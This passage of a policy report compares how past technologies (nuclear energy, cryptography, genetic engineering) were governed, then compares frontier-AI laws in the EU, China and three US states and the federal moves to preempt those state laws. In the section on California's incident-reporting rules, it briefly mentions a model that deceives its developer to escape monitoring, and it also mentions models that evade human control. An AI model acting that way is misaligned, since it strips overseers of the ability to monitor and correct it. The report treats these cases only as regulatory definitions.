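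The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed the order of steps that was safer for itself. Under the American order, other countries would open their territory to inspection while the United States still had its monopoly on atomic weapons. The Soviet order would have ended that monopoly before anyone could check on Soviet research. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but it went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The McMahon Act, which Truman signed in the middle of these talks, barred sharing even industrial nuclear information with other nations until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. A treaty on AGI would raise the same question of who gives up an advantage first.

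President Eisenhower wanted the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage American industry to develop nuclear power, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Acts*, and in 1954 a new law let private companies build reactors. The AEC now had to promote nuclear power and decide whether each reactor was safe, while still making bombs. In 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability for accidents, an example of what James Q. Wilson called client politics. Critics complained that the AEC neglected safety and the environment, and in 1971 a federal appeals court rebuked it for reading environmental law too narrowly.

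In 1974 Congress voted to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), moving safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons to a separate agency. The AEC's record resembles regulatory capture, but the industry had little need to capture the agency, because Congress had ordered it to promote the industry as well as regulate it. The same conflict would arise if a government told one agency both to win a race to AGI and to keep AGI safe.

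### Cryptography

For decades the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, had a near-monopoly on advanced American cryptography. That near-monopoly ended in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that others could monitor.

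The NSA wanted to keep strong encryption away from foreigners so it could go on reading their messages, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) wanted its wiretaps to remain useful. Academics wanted to publish, and software companies wanted to sell the same product everywhere. A movement of programmers who called themselves cypherpunks wanted encryption that no state could break.

The NSA first tried to control cryptography research. It pressed academics to withdraw papers, sought restrictions on their grants and set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing papers before publication, which many researchers accepted. Leung writes that officials soon recognised that these efforts would fail and turned their attention to the companies' products.

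Products were easier to control because American law treated encryption as a munition, which companies needed a licence to export. From 1992 they could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French researcher found such a key in eight days using the spare time of about 120 computers. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the same search for a 128-bit key, which software sold to American customers could use, would have taken 2^88 times as long.

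The 40-bit limit was simple to check, but faster computers kept reducing the protection it allowed, and officials had to renegotiate it. Compute thresholds have a similar weakness, because better training methods can make a fixed amount of computation produce a more dangerous model.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release the halves to investigators with legal authority for a wiretap. Companies did not have to use the chip, but the government planned to buy it in quantity and hoped that private buyers would follow. Civil liberties groups and most of the software industry objected. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the part of the system that gave the government access to calls.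 Hardly anyone outside government bought the chip.

The companies then won most of what they wanted on exports. They argued mainly that foreign customers would otherwise buy strong encryption from foreign firms. Academics supplied technical evidence and went to court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, persuaded a federal appeals panel in 1999 that source code was a form of speech, although the court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case.

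Under new rules in January 2000, companies could export retail encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single government review. Yandle's theory fits this outcome well. The privacy campaigners were the Baptists and the exporters were the bootleggers. Both could support the same text, although in this case they wanted a looser rule rather than a stricter one.

It is harder to say how much the NSA lost. The 2000 rules still let the government examine a product before its export, and the agency could also influence encryption without a rule. Leung describes covert lobbying for weaker technical standards. Some of the companies that had changed the law also continued to cooperate with the NSA. Leung describes a group of service providers and security companies that did so out of public view, while famous consumer brands refused. She cites a 2013 Reuters report of a secret contract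 between the NSA and a pioneer of the security industry.

### Genetic engineering

In 1973 biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying, say, genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

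At this stage, the main groups competing over the rules were the biologists, the government agencies that funded them and the public. There was hardly any industry to lobby. The biologists wanted to avoid an accident, but they also wanted to resume their work and keep Congress from writing the rules. Their funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), wanted safe research it could defend in public. Residents near the laboratories wanted a say in a risk they would share.

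About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment and to put off the most dangerous ones. Lawyers at the meeting warned them that they could face lawsuits if anyone fell ill, giving them another reason to agree. The organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda. This made agreement easier, but it also meant that scientists decided which dangers the meeting would consider.

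The NIH turned the recommendations into guidelines in June 1976. These set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities, required weakened bacteria for riskier work, and banned a few kinds of experiment. An institution that broke the guidelines could lose its grants, but companies that took no NIH money did not have to follow them.

The strongest challenge came from the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory of the second-highest containment level. Some Harvard biologists opposed the plan. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and in July 1976 the council halted the riskier research for three months, then extended the halt. It also appointed a board of residents, with no specialists in the field, to study the question.

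After months of testimony, the board concluded that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council made these terms law for everyone in the city. People with no expertise had written a rule that was slightly stricter than the experts' guidelines and closed their largest gap by covering companies.

On the whole, though, the biologists won. They lobbied against the bills Congress considered in 1977, and none passed. Starting in 1978, the NIH relaxed its guidelines as experiments failed to reveal the dangers people had feared. Public-interest theory would predict this relaxation, but so would a theory in which scientists control the rules and want cheaper compliance.

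The 1974 pause is relevant to whether AGI developers could restrain themselves. Berg and his colleagues accepted limits on their own next experiments, as we would expect of people who sincerely want restraint. They also had little money to lose by waiting, because the first company built on recombinant DNA, Genentech, wasn't founded until 1976. A pause would cost a frontier AI company far more and could let a competitor overtake it.

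### Leung's comparison of earlier technologies

Leung looked for a common pattern in technologies like these. She chose her cases by three properties: economic value that developers can capture, relevance to national security, and usefulness across many fields. Among seven candidates, she rated biotechnology and cryptography high on all three, and aerospace high on the first two and moderate on the third. She left out nuclear technology because she rated it low on usefulness across fields.

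Her model divides a technology's development into three phases. First, the state funds research of uncertain value. Then products appear, and private investors replace the state as the main source of money. Finally, a few companies dominate the market and their conflicts with the state grow, often after an accident or misuse. The model predicts that companies will gain money and inventive capacity over time, while the state will make more use of legislation, a resource only it has.

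The model makes seven predictions about how states, firms and researchers will cooperate or clash. Leung's summary table compares each prediction with the three cases, and by a simple count 16 of the 21 results match. The predictions about cooperation, such as the state's growing dependence on commercial technology, came true in all three cases. Of the 12 results about conflict, only 7 match. In all three cases the state tried harder over time to stop companies from spreading their technology abroad. But companies faced a public backlash for selling to the state only in cryptography, and researchers clashed with companies over ethics only in biotechnology.

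The count overstates the evidence for the model. Leung based the first version on existing literature and intuition, then used the same cases to refine it, so they are not an independent test. The model also predicts when conflicts will arise but not who will win them, which matters more for the control of AGI rules. Cryptography counts in the model's favour because the state tried to restrict exports, even though it eventually gave way.

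Leung's explanation of the failed predictions may be more useful than the model itself. She points to whether the technology began in defence or civilian research, whether its makers depend on the state as a customer, and whether the public can see what they do. Aerospace companies needed government contracts, which gave the state more power over them. AI companies seemed less dependent on the state when she wrote. She cites a government audit which found that defence contracts brought the most innovative American companies less than 2 per cent of their revenue in 2016. When the state buys so little from companies, it has to rely more on law to influence them.

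She expected Washington to use export controls on AI and to find them of limited use against software. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, which confirmed the first forecast but didn't test the second, because chips are hardware. The first forecast was not bold, since the Commerce Department had said in November 2018 that it was considering such controls.

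She also expected researchers to lose influence. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees had signed a letter against a Pentagon project to analyse drone video, and Google had decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI weapons. Google dropped that promise in February 2025, which fits her forecast, but one company's decision is weak evidence about a whole profession.

### Testing the analogies

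The table compares the three technologies with frontier AI on the points most likely to affect who can control the rules.

| | Nuclear energy, 1945–1946 | Cryptography, 1976–2000 | Genetic engineering, 1974–1977 | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owned it | The US Army | The NSA at first, then also universities and companies | Mostly universities with public grants | Companies |
| How visible it was | Large plants, secret designs | Products on open sale, copies impossible to track | Small laboratories, published results | Large data centres, hidden work inside them |
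| How many could build it | One country until 1949 | Anyone with the published methods and a computer | Specialist laboratories in many countries | A few companies at the frontier, many more that can run or adapt released models |
| Who prevailed | Civilian officials | Companies and academics | Biologists and their funder | Undecided |

Nuclear energy differs from AGI most in its ownership. In 1946 Congress could use the McMahon Act to move the whole technology from one part of the government to another without taking it from a private owner. To get the same degree of control over frontier models, a government would have to buy the companies that build them, seize those companies or commandeer their work. The Act is therefore a poor guide to conflicts between a government and companies, but a better one to disputes within a government, such as one between a defence ministry and a civilian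 agency that both want to supervise AGI.

AI also has a wider range of uses than nuclear energy did. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) compares frontier AI to electricity rather than to a specific tool or weapon. One commission could take charge of all nuclear work in 1946 partly because there was no civilian nuclear industry to object. *Atomic Energy Acts* quotes Congress's statement in the Act that nobody could yet determine the effects of civilian use. Hospitals, banks and schools already use AI, so a similar commission for AI would meet the kind of opposition that Becker's theory predicts.

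The best analogy for how easily regulators can find and count AI models may change during a single model's life. Training at the frontier takes a large data centre and scarce chips, which an inspector can find and count, much like a uranium enrichment plant. Once the trained parameters are public or stolen, anyone can copy them like an encryption program, and a national rule mostly binds people willing to obey it. A government that wants nuclear-style control would have to apply it before release, when the developer still knows far more about the model than the government does.

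The stakes were also lower in cryptography than they might be with AGI. If the NSA was right about exports, looser rules meant less intelligence and some unsolved crimes. Congress and the White House could accept those losses in return for a growing software industry. They might have decided differently if a mistake could have killed millions of people, so the companies' victory is weak evidence of how a government would treat a system it believed to be catastrophic.

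The choice of cases also introduces bias. *Advanced AI governance* distinguishes historical studies of whether anyone managed to start governing a technology from studies of whether particular regulatory tools worked. Most famous cases involve public fights over rules, which leaves out technologies that spread without a fight. Leung also considered only mature technologies, and her American cases cannot show how a weaker or an authoritarian state would behave.

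Hindsight can also affect the ratings. Leung rated microprocessors low on relevance to security, and three years later they became the main target of American export controls on AI.

Three cases are also too few to separate the possible causes. The army lost to civilians where the state owned the technology, the weapons were terrifying and there was no industry. Companies won where the methods were public, the harms were modest and exports were valuable. Any of these conditions could explain the results, and AGI combines some from each case. The cases are better evidence against claims that something can never happen. For example, an army did lose formal control of a technology it owned, and scientists did postpone two kinds of experiment for several months because they feared an accident.

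Who won also depends on the period considered. By 1977 the biologists had kept Congress from regulating their laboratories. Leung recounts that after the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress restricted foreign researchers' access to sensitive biological work, and the government created an advisory board for research that could help someone make a weapon. These measures brought security concerns into the rules about 25 years after the organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda.

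## Comparing the rules of the European Union, China and American states

By October 2026, the European Union, China and three American states had adopted binding rules for advanced AI. None of these rules regulates AGI by name, so each relies on a stand-in, such as an amount of computation or whether a service is open to the public. The lawmakers' stated goals include a single market, fundamental rights, social stability, industrial growth and the prevention of catastrophe. The table compares the main texts by the five features that can show whose goals a rule serves.

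| | European Union | China | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Interim Measures on generative AI | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | August 2023 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration January 2027, framework and audits January 2028 |
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Providers of services open to the public in mainland China | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California |
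| Who is exempt | Defence and national security, and in part open-source models | Research, and systems not offered to the public | Harm from lawful federal activity | The same, plus academic research and a state computing project | Harm from lawful federal activity |
| Harms named | Damage to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | Subversion, separatism, instability, discrimination, false information and others | One incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage | As in California | As in California |
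| Who sees the information | Mainly the EU's AI Office | Mainly the Cyberspace Administration | The public in part, and the state emergency office | The public in part, and a new office in the financial regulator | The public in part, an auditor, the emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Who enforces, and the penalty | European Commission, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies, including by suspending a service | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation | Attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general, up to $1 million, then $3 million |

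### The European Union

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform many different tasks and that other firms can build into their products. The model's provider must document it, give information to the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can classify models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

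Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that these duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for another year. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers the Commission has held since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order corrections, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, whereas California can demand at most $1 million per violation.

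The Commission may lack the staff to use these powers fully. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the research group Pour Demain found the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate. The group recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) says the AI Act aims to improve the internal market and promote trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. The Act's text supports the market goal most clearly, because it gives a provider the same duties in every member state and, for general-purpose models, a single supervisor. The Act's legal basis is weaker evidence of this goal. *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026) cites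 Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. But the EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and they contain no general power over the safety of AI, so drafters who cared only about safety would probably have cited the same article.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, delayed some of the AI Act's protections for individual rights but did not change the start of enforcement against general-purpose models. The delayed rules, for "high-risk" systems, cover AI used in decisions such as hiring, lending and policing, where it can most directly harm an individual's rights. They were due to apply in August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes how the Omnibus moved the deadline to December 2027 for uses such as hiring,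 and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French developer Mistral, published a letter asking for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They got a 16-month delay for most high-risk uses and none for general-purpose models. Peltzman's model predicts this kind of partial success. But the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late, which would have been a reason for delay even without the letter.

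The Omnibus also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content of people without their consent. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after such images, made with its Grok tool, appeared there. Within weeks, member states were discussing a ban. Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a collection of their comments on the draft, records that Slovenia supported Spain's efforts to prohibit malicious content but warned against duplicating existing laws. This resembles Wilson's entrepreneurial politics, with the Grok images as the scandal. Europe's commitment to rights thus appears strongest where the harm was visible and the ban cost most companies little.

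In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice explaining how providers could meet the rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. All of them must still obey the Act if they offer such models in the EU.

### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI contain no compute threshold. Their strictest duties apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, whose providers must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the state. A small chatbot with a large audience could therefore face closer supervision than a much more capable model kept inside a laboratory. A government worried about what citizens read and organise is more likely to choose this trigger than one worried mainly about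 catastrophe.

China's interim Measures on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites subversion, promotes separatism or undermines social stability. The Measures also prohibit discrimination and protect personal data and intellectual property, so political control is not their only purpose. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which is also an office of the Communist Party, issued the Measures with six other agencies and is their main enforcer.

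In February 2024 a Chinese standards committee published a technical document that set numerical tests for these values. It required providers to keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model had to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on one list and no more than 5 per cent of those on another, which included questions about China's political system, history and culture. The limit on refusals means that a company cannot comply by offering a model that avoids every delicate subject. The limit may serve commerce, because such a model would be tiresome to use, but it also obliges the model to give an acceptable answer.

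China's aim of promoting industrial growth is clearest in what the authorities removed from the draft rules. The April 2023 draft covered research and development, required providers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data, and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final version, published three months later, exempted developers who do not serve the public, required only effective measures to improve the data, and replaced the specific fines with a reference to penalties in existing laws. It did not relax the political prohibitions. These are among the hardest rules for a developer to satisfy, so if the Cyberspace Administration had simply given way to industry, it might have relaxed them too.

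Later rules cover AI services that imitate a human personality and form emotional ties with users. The Cyberspace Administration published a draft in December 2025. Providers would have to tell users they were dealing with AI, remind them to take a break after two hours, and have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. Children would need a guardian's consent to use AI for emotional companionship. Services with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users would need a security assessment. The draft repeated earlier political prohibitions, but it also reads partly as consumer protection, and several of its clauses would fit in a European or Californian law. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents.

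A government's purchases can reveal goals that its rules for companies do not. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined about 3 million Chinese government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports. When unrest broke out in an area, the local government bought more facial-recognition AI and high-resolution cameras in the following quarter.

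To test whether the technology curbed unrest, they used the weather, since people protest less when it is bad. Weather suited to protest was followed by more unrest in places that had bought little facial recognition, but the link was weaker in places that had bought a lot. They also found that AI firms produced about 49 per cent more software in the two years after winning a government contract, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export.

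The timing of the purchases is good evidence that local officials wanted AI for political control, and the suppliers' growth shows that this goal need not conflict with industrial growth. The evidence that surveillance reduced unrest is less direct. News reports may miss protests because of censorship, and if censors work harder where the police have more cameras, surveillance would appear to reduce unrest more than it did. The study covers facial recognition before 2021 rather than general-purpose models, and local purchasing rather than the national agency that writes the rules. Still, its results fit the Interim Measures, which restrict what companies offer the public and do not cover systems that the police use internally.

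In September 2025, Chinese authorities published the second version of an AI safety governance framework, which discusses catastrophic risks such as loss of human control and AI helping people make weapons. The framework is voluntary, while China's requirements on political content are binding.

### The American states

The three American laws share much of their wording, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as using the same core template. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the European one for systemic risk. The laws' main duties apply to "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

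In California, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can sue a company that breaks its own framework, according to the enacted text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The state therefore formally controls compliance, but the company decides most of what it must comply with. This could lead a cautious legal department to promise less. A company may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. None of the three laws lets officials block the release of a model for being too dangerous.

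The definition of harm is also narrow. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but a theft of model weights (the trained parameters) qualifies only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the developer would have no clear duty to report the theft itself. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can qualify without any injury, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

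Companies may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish. Public records laws don't cover their incident reports or the summaries they submit on risks from models used only inside the company. Companies normally submit these summaries every three months, but in California a company can choose another reasonable schedule on its own. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows a different schedule only if the regulator agrees. It also requires incident reports within 72 hours and makes large developers pay the running costs of the new office that supervises them. The office can write further rules on reporting and publication, so New York has more scope than California to tighten its requirements without a new statute.

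Illinois also requires audits, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call a significant step beyond the other two states. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may redact the audit report before giving the state a copy. Because the developer chooses the auditor, one who hopes to be rehired has some reason to be lenient. The audit checks whether the developer met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, not whether the model is safe.

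Two California bills from 2025 took other approaches to private inspectors. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers. As introduced, it gave certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Supporters saw this as an incentive to meet high standards, but it would also have let companies choose the most lenient certifier unless the state policed the certifiers well. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. This addressed a weakness in the Illinois law, which requires competence and independence but creates no licensing body to check them.

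Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly would protect developers more directly. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and met other conditions. A liability shield is client politics in Wilson's scheme, but leading developers were divided over this one. WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

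The findings at the start of SB 53 state both goals of the American template. Legislators wrote that advanced systems might pose catastrophic risks, and that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) also promises both innovation and public safety. The law's list of harms matches the concern about catastrophe. It covers weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade human control, but leaves out discrimination, lost jobs and political persuasion. However, the law's tools are mild for harms of that size. Its industrial policy is also modest. It set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, but that section takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

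The legislature also found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Making this practice law costs the leaders little and stops a rival from saving money by abandoning it. Yandle's coalition could explain that choice, but a legislature would also make it if it wanted a rule that companies could follow at once.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before it passed. OpenAI had urged Governor Newsom to treat companies as already complying with state rules if they followed the European code or reached an agreement with federal authorities. Several technology trade associations opposed the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke favourably of New York's law after the governor signed it, and both called for federal legislation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed such state rules. This pattern suggests that the laws burden the leading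 developers less than stricter or less uniform rules would have.

The state laws also defer to the federal government in some cases. All three exclude harm from lawful federal activity, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. Illinois will accept compliance with equivalent federal rules in place of its own, but only if the federal rules require audits at least as strict. That condition could matter in the dispute over federal preemption.

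### Coding the goals of many laws

Readers who compare a few laws by hand may find what they expect to find. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, tried to make the comparison systematic. They chose five policy goals: safety, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. After interviews with 24 experts, they divided these goals into 31 more specific topics, such as incident reporting and export controls, and gave each topic a weight.

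Their software splits a law into overlapping passages of 200 words. It converts each passage, and the description of each topic, into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a·b) / (|a||b|)

For each topic, the software keeps only the similarity score of the law's closest-matching passage. It then weights and combines these topic scores to give the law a score on each goal. The researchers applied this method to 91 selected policies, most of them American, and tested the categories on 883 other documents from American public bodies.

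Most of the similarity scores for the 91 policies fell between 40 and 65 out of 100, and few laws concentrated on one goal. For 73 of the policies, the highest score matched the category the researchers had assigned. The EU's AI Act scored higher on safety (61.4) than on national security (52.9), but the 20 policies classified as safety policies averaged slightly higher on national security (54.7) than on safety (53.3). On the 883 documents, the researchers' method and two commercial AI models also disagreed most over whether a text was mainly about safety or national security.

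Part of this overlap is built into the method, because cybersecurity counts towards both goals. The scores are also not reliable evidence of motives. The AI Act has a score for national security, for example, even though it expressly excludes systems used only for that purpose. Carvão and colleagues caution that the scores show whether a topic is present, not whether a clause promotes, restricts or exempts it. Scores can also vary with the tool used. For the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms, their method gave 50.3 for competition and 39.2 for industrial policy, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, using the same criteria, gave 100 and 2.5.

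The safest finding is therefore that AI laws rarely use the language of only one goal. This is a poor basis for ranking goals. The larger test also leaves out foreign governments, so it provides no check on the reading of Chinese rules given above. The method would be more informative if coders also recorded who must do what and who escapes the duty, as the five features do.

Carvão and colleagues also describe how Pham and others at the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University searched 1,804 state and federal bills for reused wording. This method suits the American template, in which three states define catastrophic risk in nearly identical terms. Copied wording can show where a clause came from, but not why a legislator copied it. A lobbyist may have asked for it, companies may want uniform duties, or someone else's text may have already survived opposition.

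### What drafting records add

An adopted text shows what was agreed, but not who demanded it or what they gave up to get it. For example, an earlier version of California's SB 53 included annual independent audits, which LegiPlex's *Artificial intelligence models*, a summary in a bill-tracking service, still describes. Someone had the audits removed after others had wanted them enough to draft them, but the final law, read alone, suggests that legislators didn't want them.

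California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, a Senate analysis of SB 53, names three advocacy groups as the bill's sources: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. A law that closely follows the leading companies' existing practice therefore began partly with campaigners. The California State Assembly committee on privacy and consumer protection called the bill "much narrower" than SB 1047, which the same senator had written and Newsom had vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a working group of experts, and SB 53 was meant to implement its recommendations. The veto may have strongly influenced the law, although the adopted text does not mention it.

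New York's law changed after the legislature passed it. The June 2025 version prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set maximum penalties of $10 million, or $30 million for repeated violations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the attorney general could have read a developer's unredacted safety protocol. The amended law removes the ban on release and cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of those amounts. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports in place of the attorney general.

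These changes all brought New York's rules closer to California's, and most favoured developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that the first bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". That objection could reflect legal concerns, companies' interests or both. Hochul's memorandum shows that she sought the changes and had the power to obtain them. Finding out who persuaded her would require other evidence, such as her office's correspondence and records of its meetings.

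## Case study: the president, Congress and the states in the United States, 2025–2026

Congress can preempt state laws on frontier AI by passing a statute, but the president can't do so by executive order, because an order only instructs the executive branch. President Trump wants a single set of national rules that places few demands on AI developers. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed such a law, and in the meantime he used executive orders, lawsuits, federal funding and persuasion.

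### Pressing the states without a statute

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led an attempt to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Republicans put a version into a large budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted for removal once the measure was bound to fail. Supporters tried again in December with the annual defence bill. MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions* reports that negotiators left out preemption of state AI laws, despite Trump's support, after strong resistance from both parties.

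Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, directing the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. States with such laws would lose access to part of a $42.5 billion federal programme for extending broadband. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists later federal moves that Butler's group disputed on the same grounds. In July 2026, for example, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, proposed a policy statement under which existing federal rules would override parts of state laws like Colorado's.

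An order that cannot cancel a state law can still make it harder for the state to keep that law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act of 2024. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a milder replacement based on giving people notice. Butler's group said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may only have sped up this change, because Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025.

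The evidence of federal influence is clearer in Utah, where a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed a law much like California's. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts that the bill passed a House committee without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. No law required Utah's senators to comply, so the White House apparently had effective control over the bill without formal control. It had less success in Illinois, which enacted its law, including audits, later that year.

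In a framework of 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to displace state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" or work against the national strategy for "global AI dominance", according to Lennett's *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026). The White House opposed creating a new federal AI regulator, preferring existing agencies and industry-led standards. States would keep their general laws, such as those protecting consumers and children. A group of Democratic senators responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would undo the December order. Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026) quotes the White House's argument that a patchwork of state laws would undermine American innovation.

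The best-known estimate of what that patchwork costs comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies. Its chief economist calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. In the same analysis, CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. The number of laws is a better guide to what companies must obey, though many of those laws have nothing to do with frontier developers.

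### A voluntary review with a classified test

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on examining advanced models before their release. The order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (AGORA, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. The order states that its section on these arrangements does not authorise a compulsory licence.

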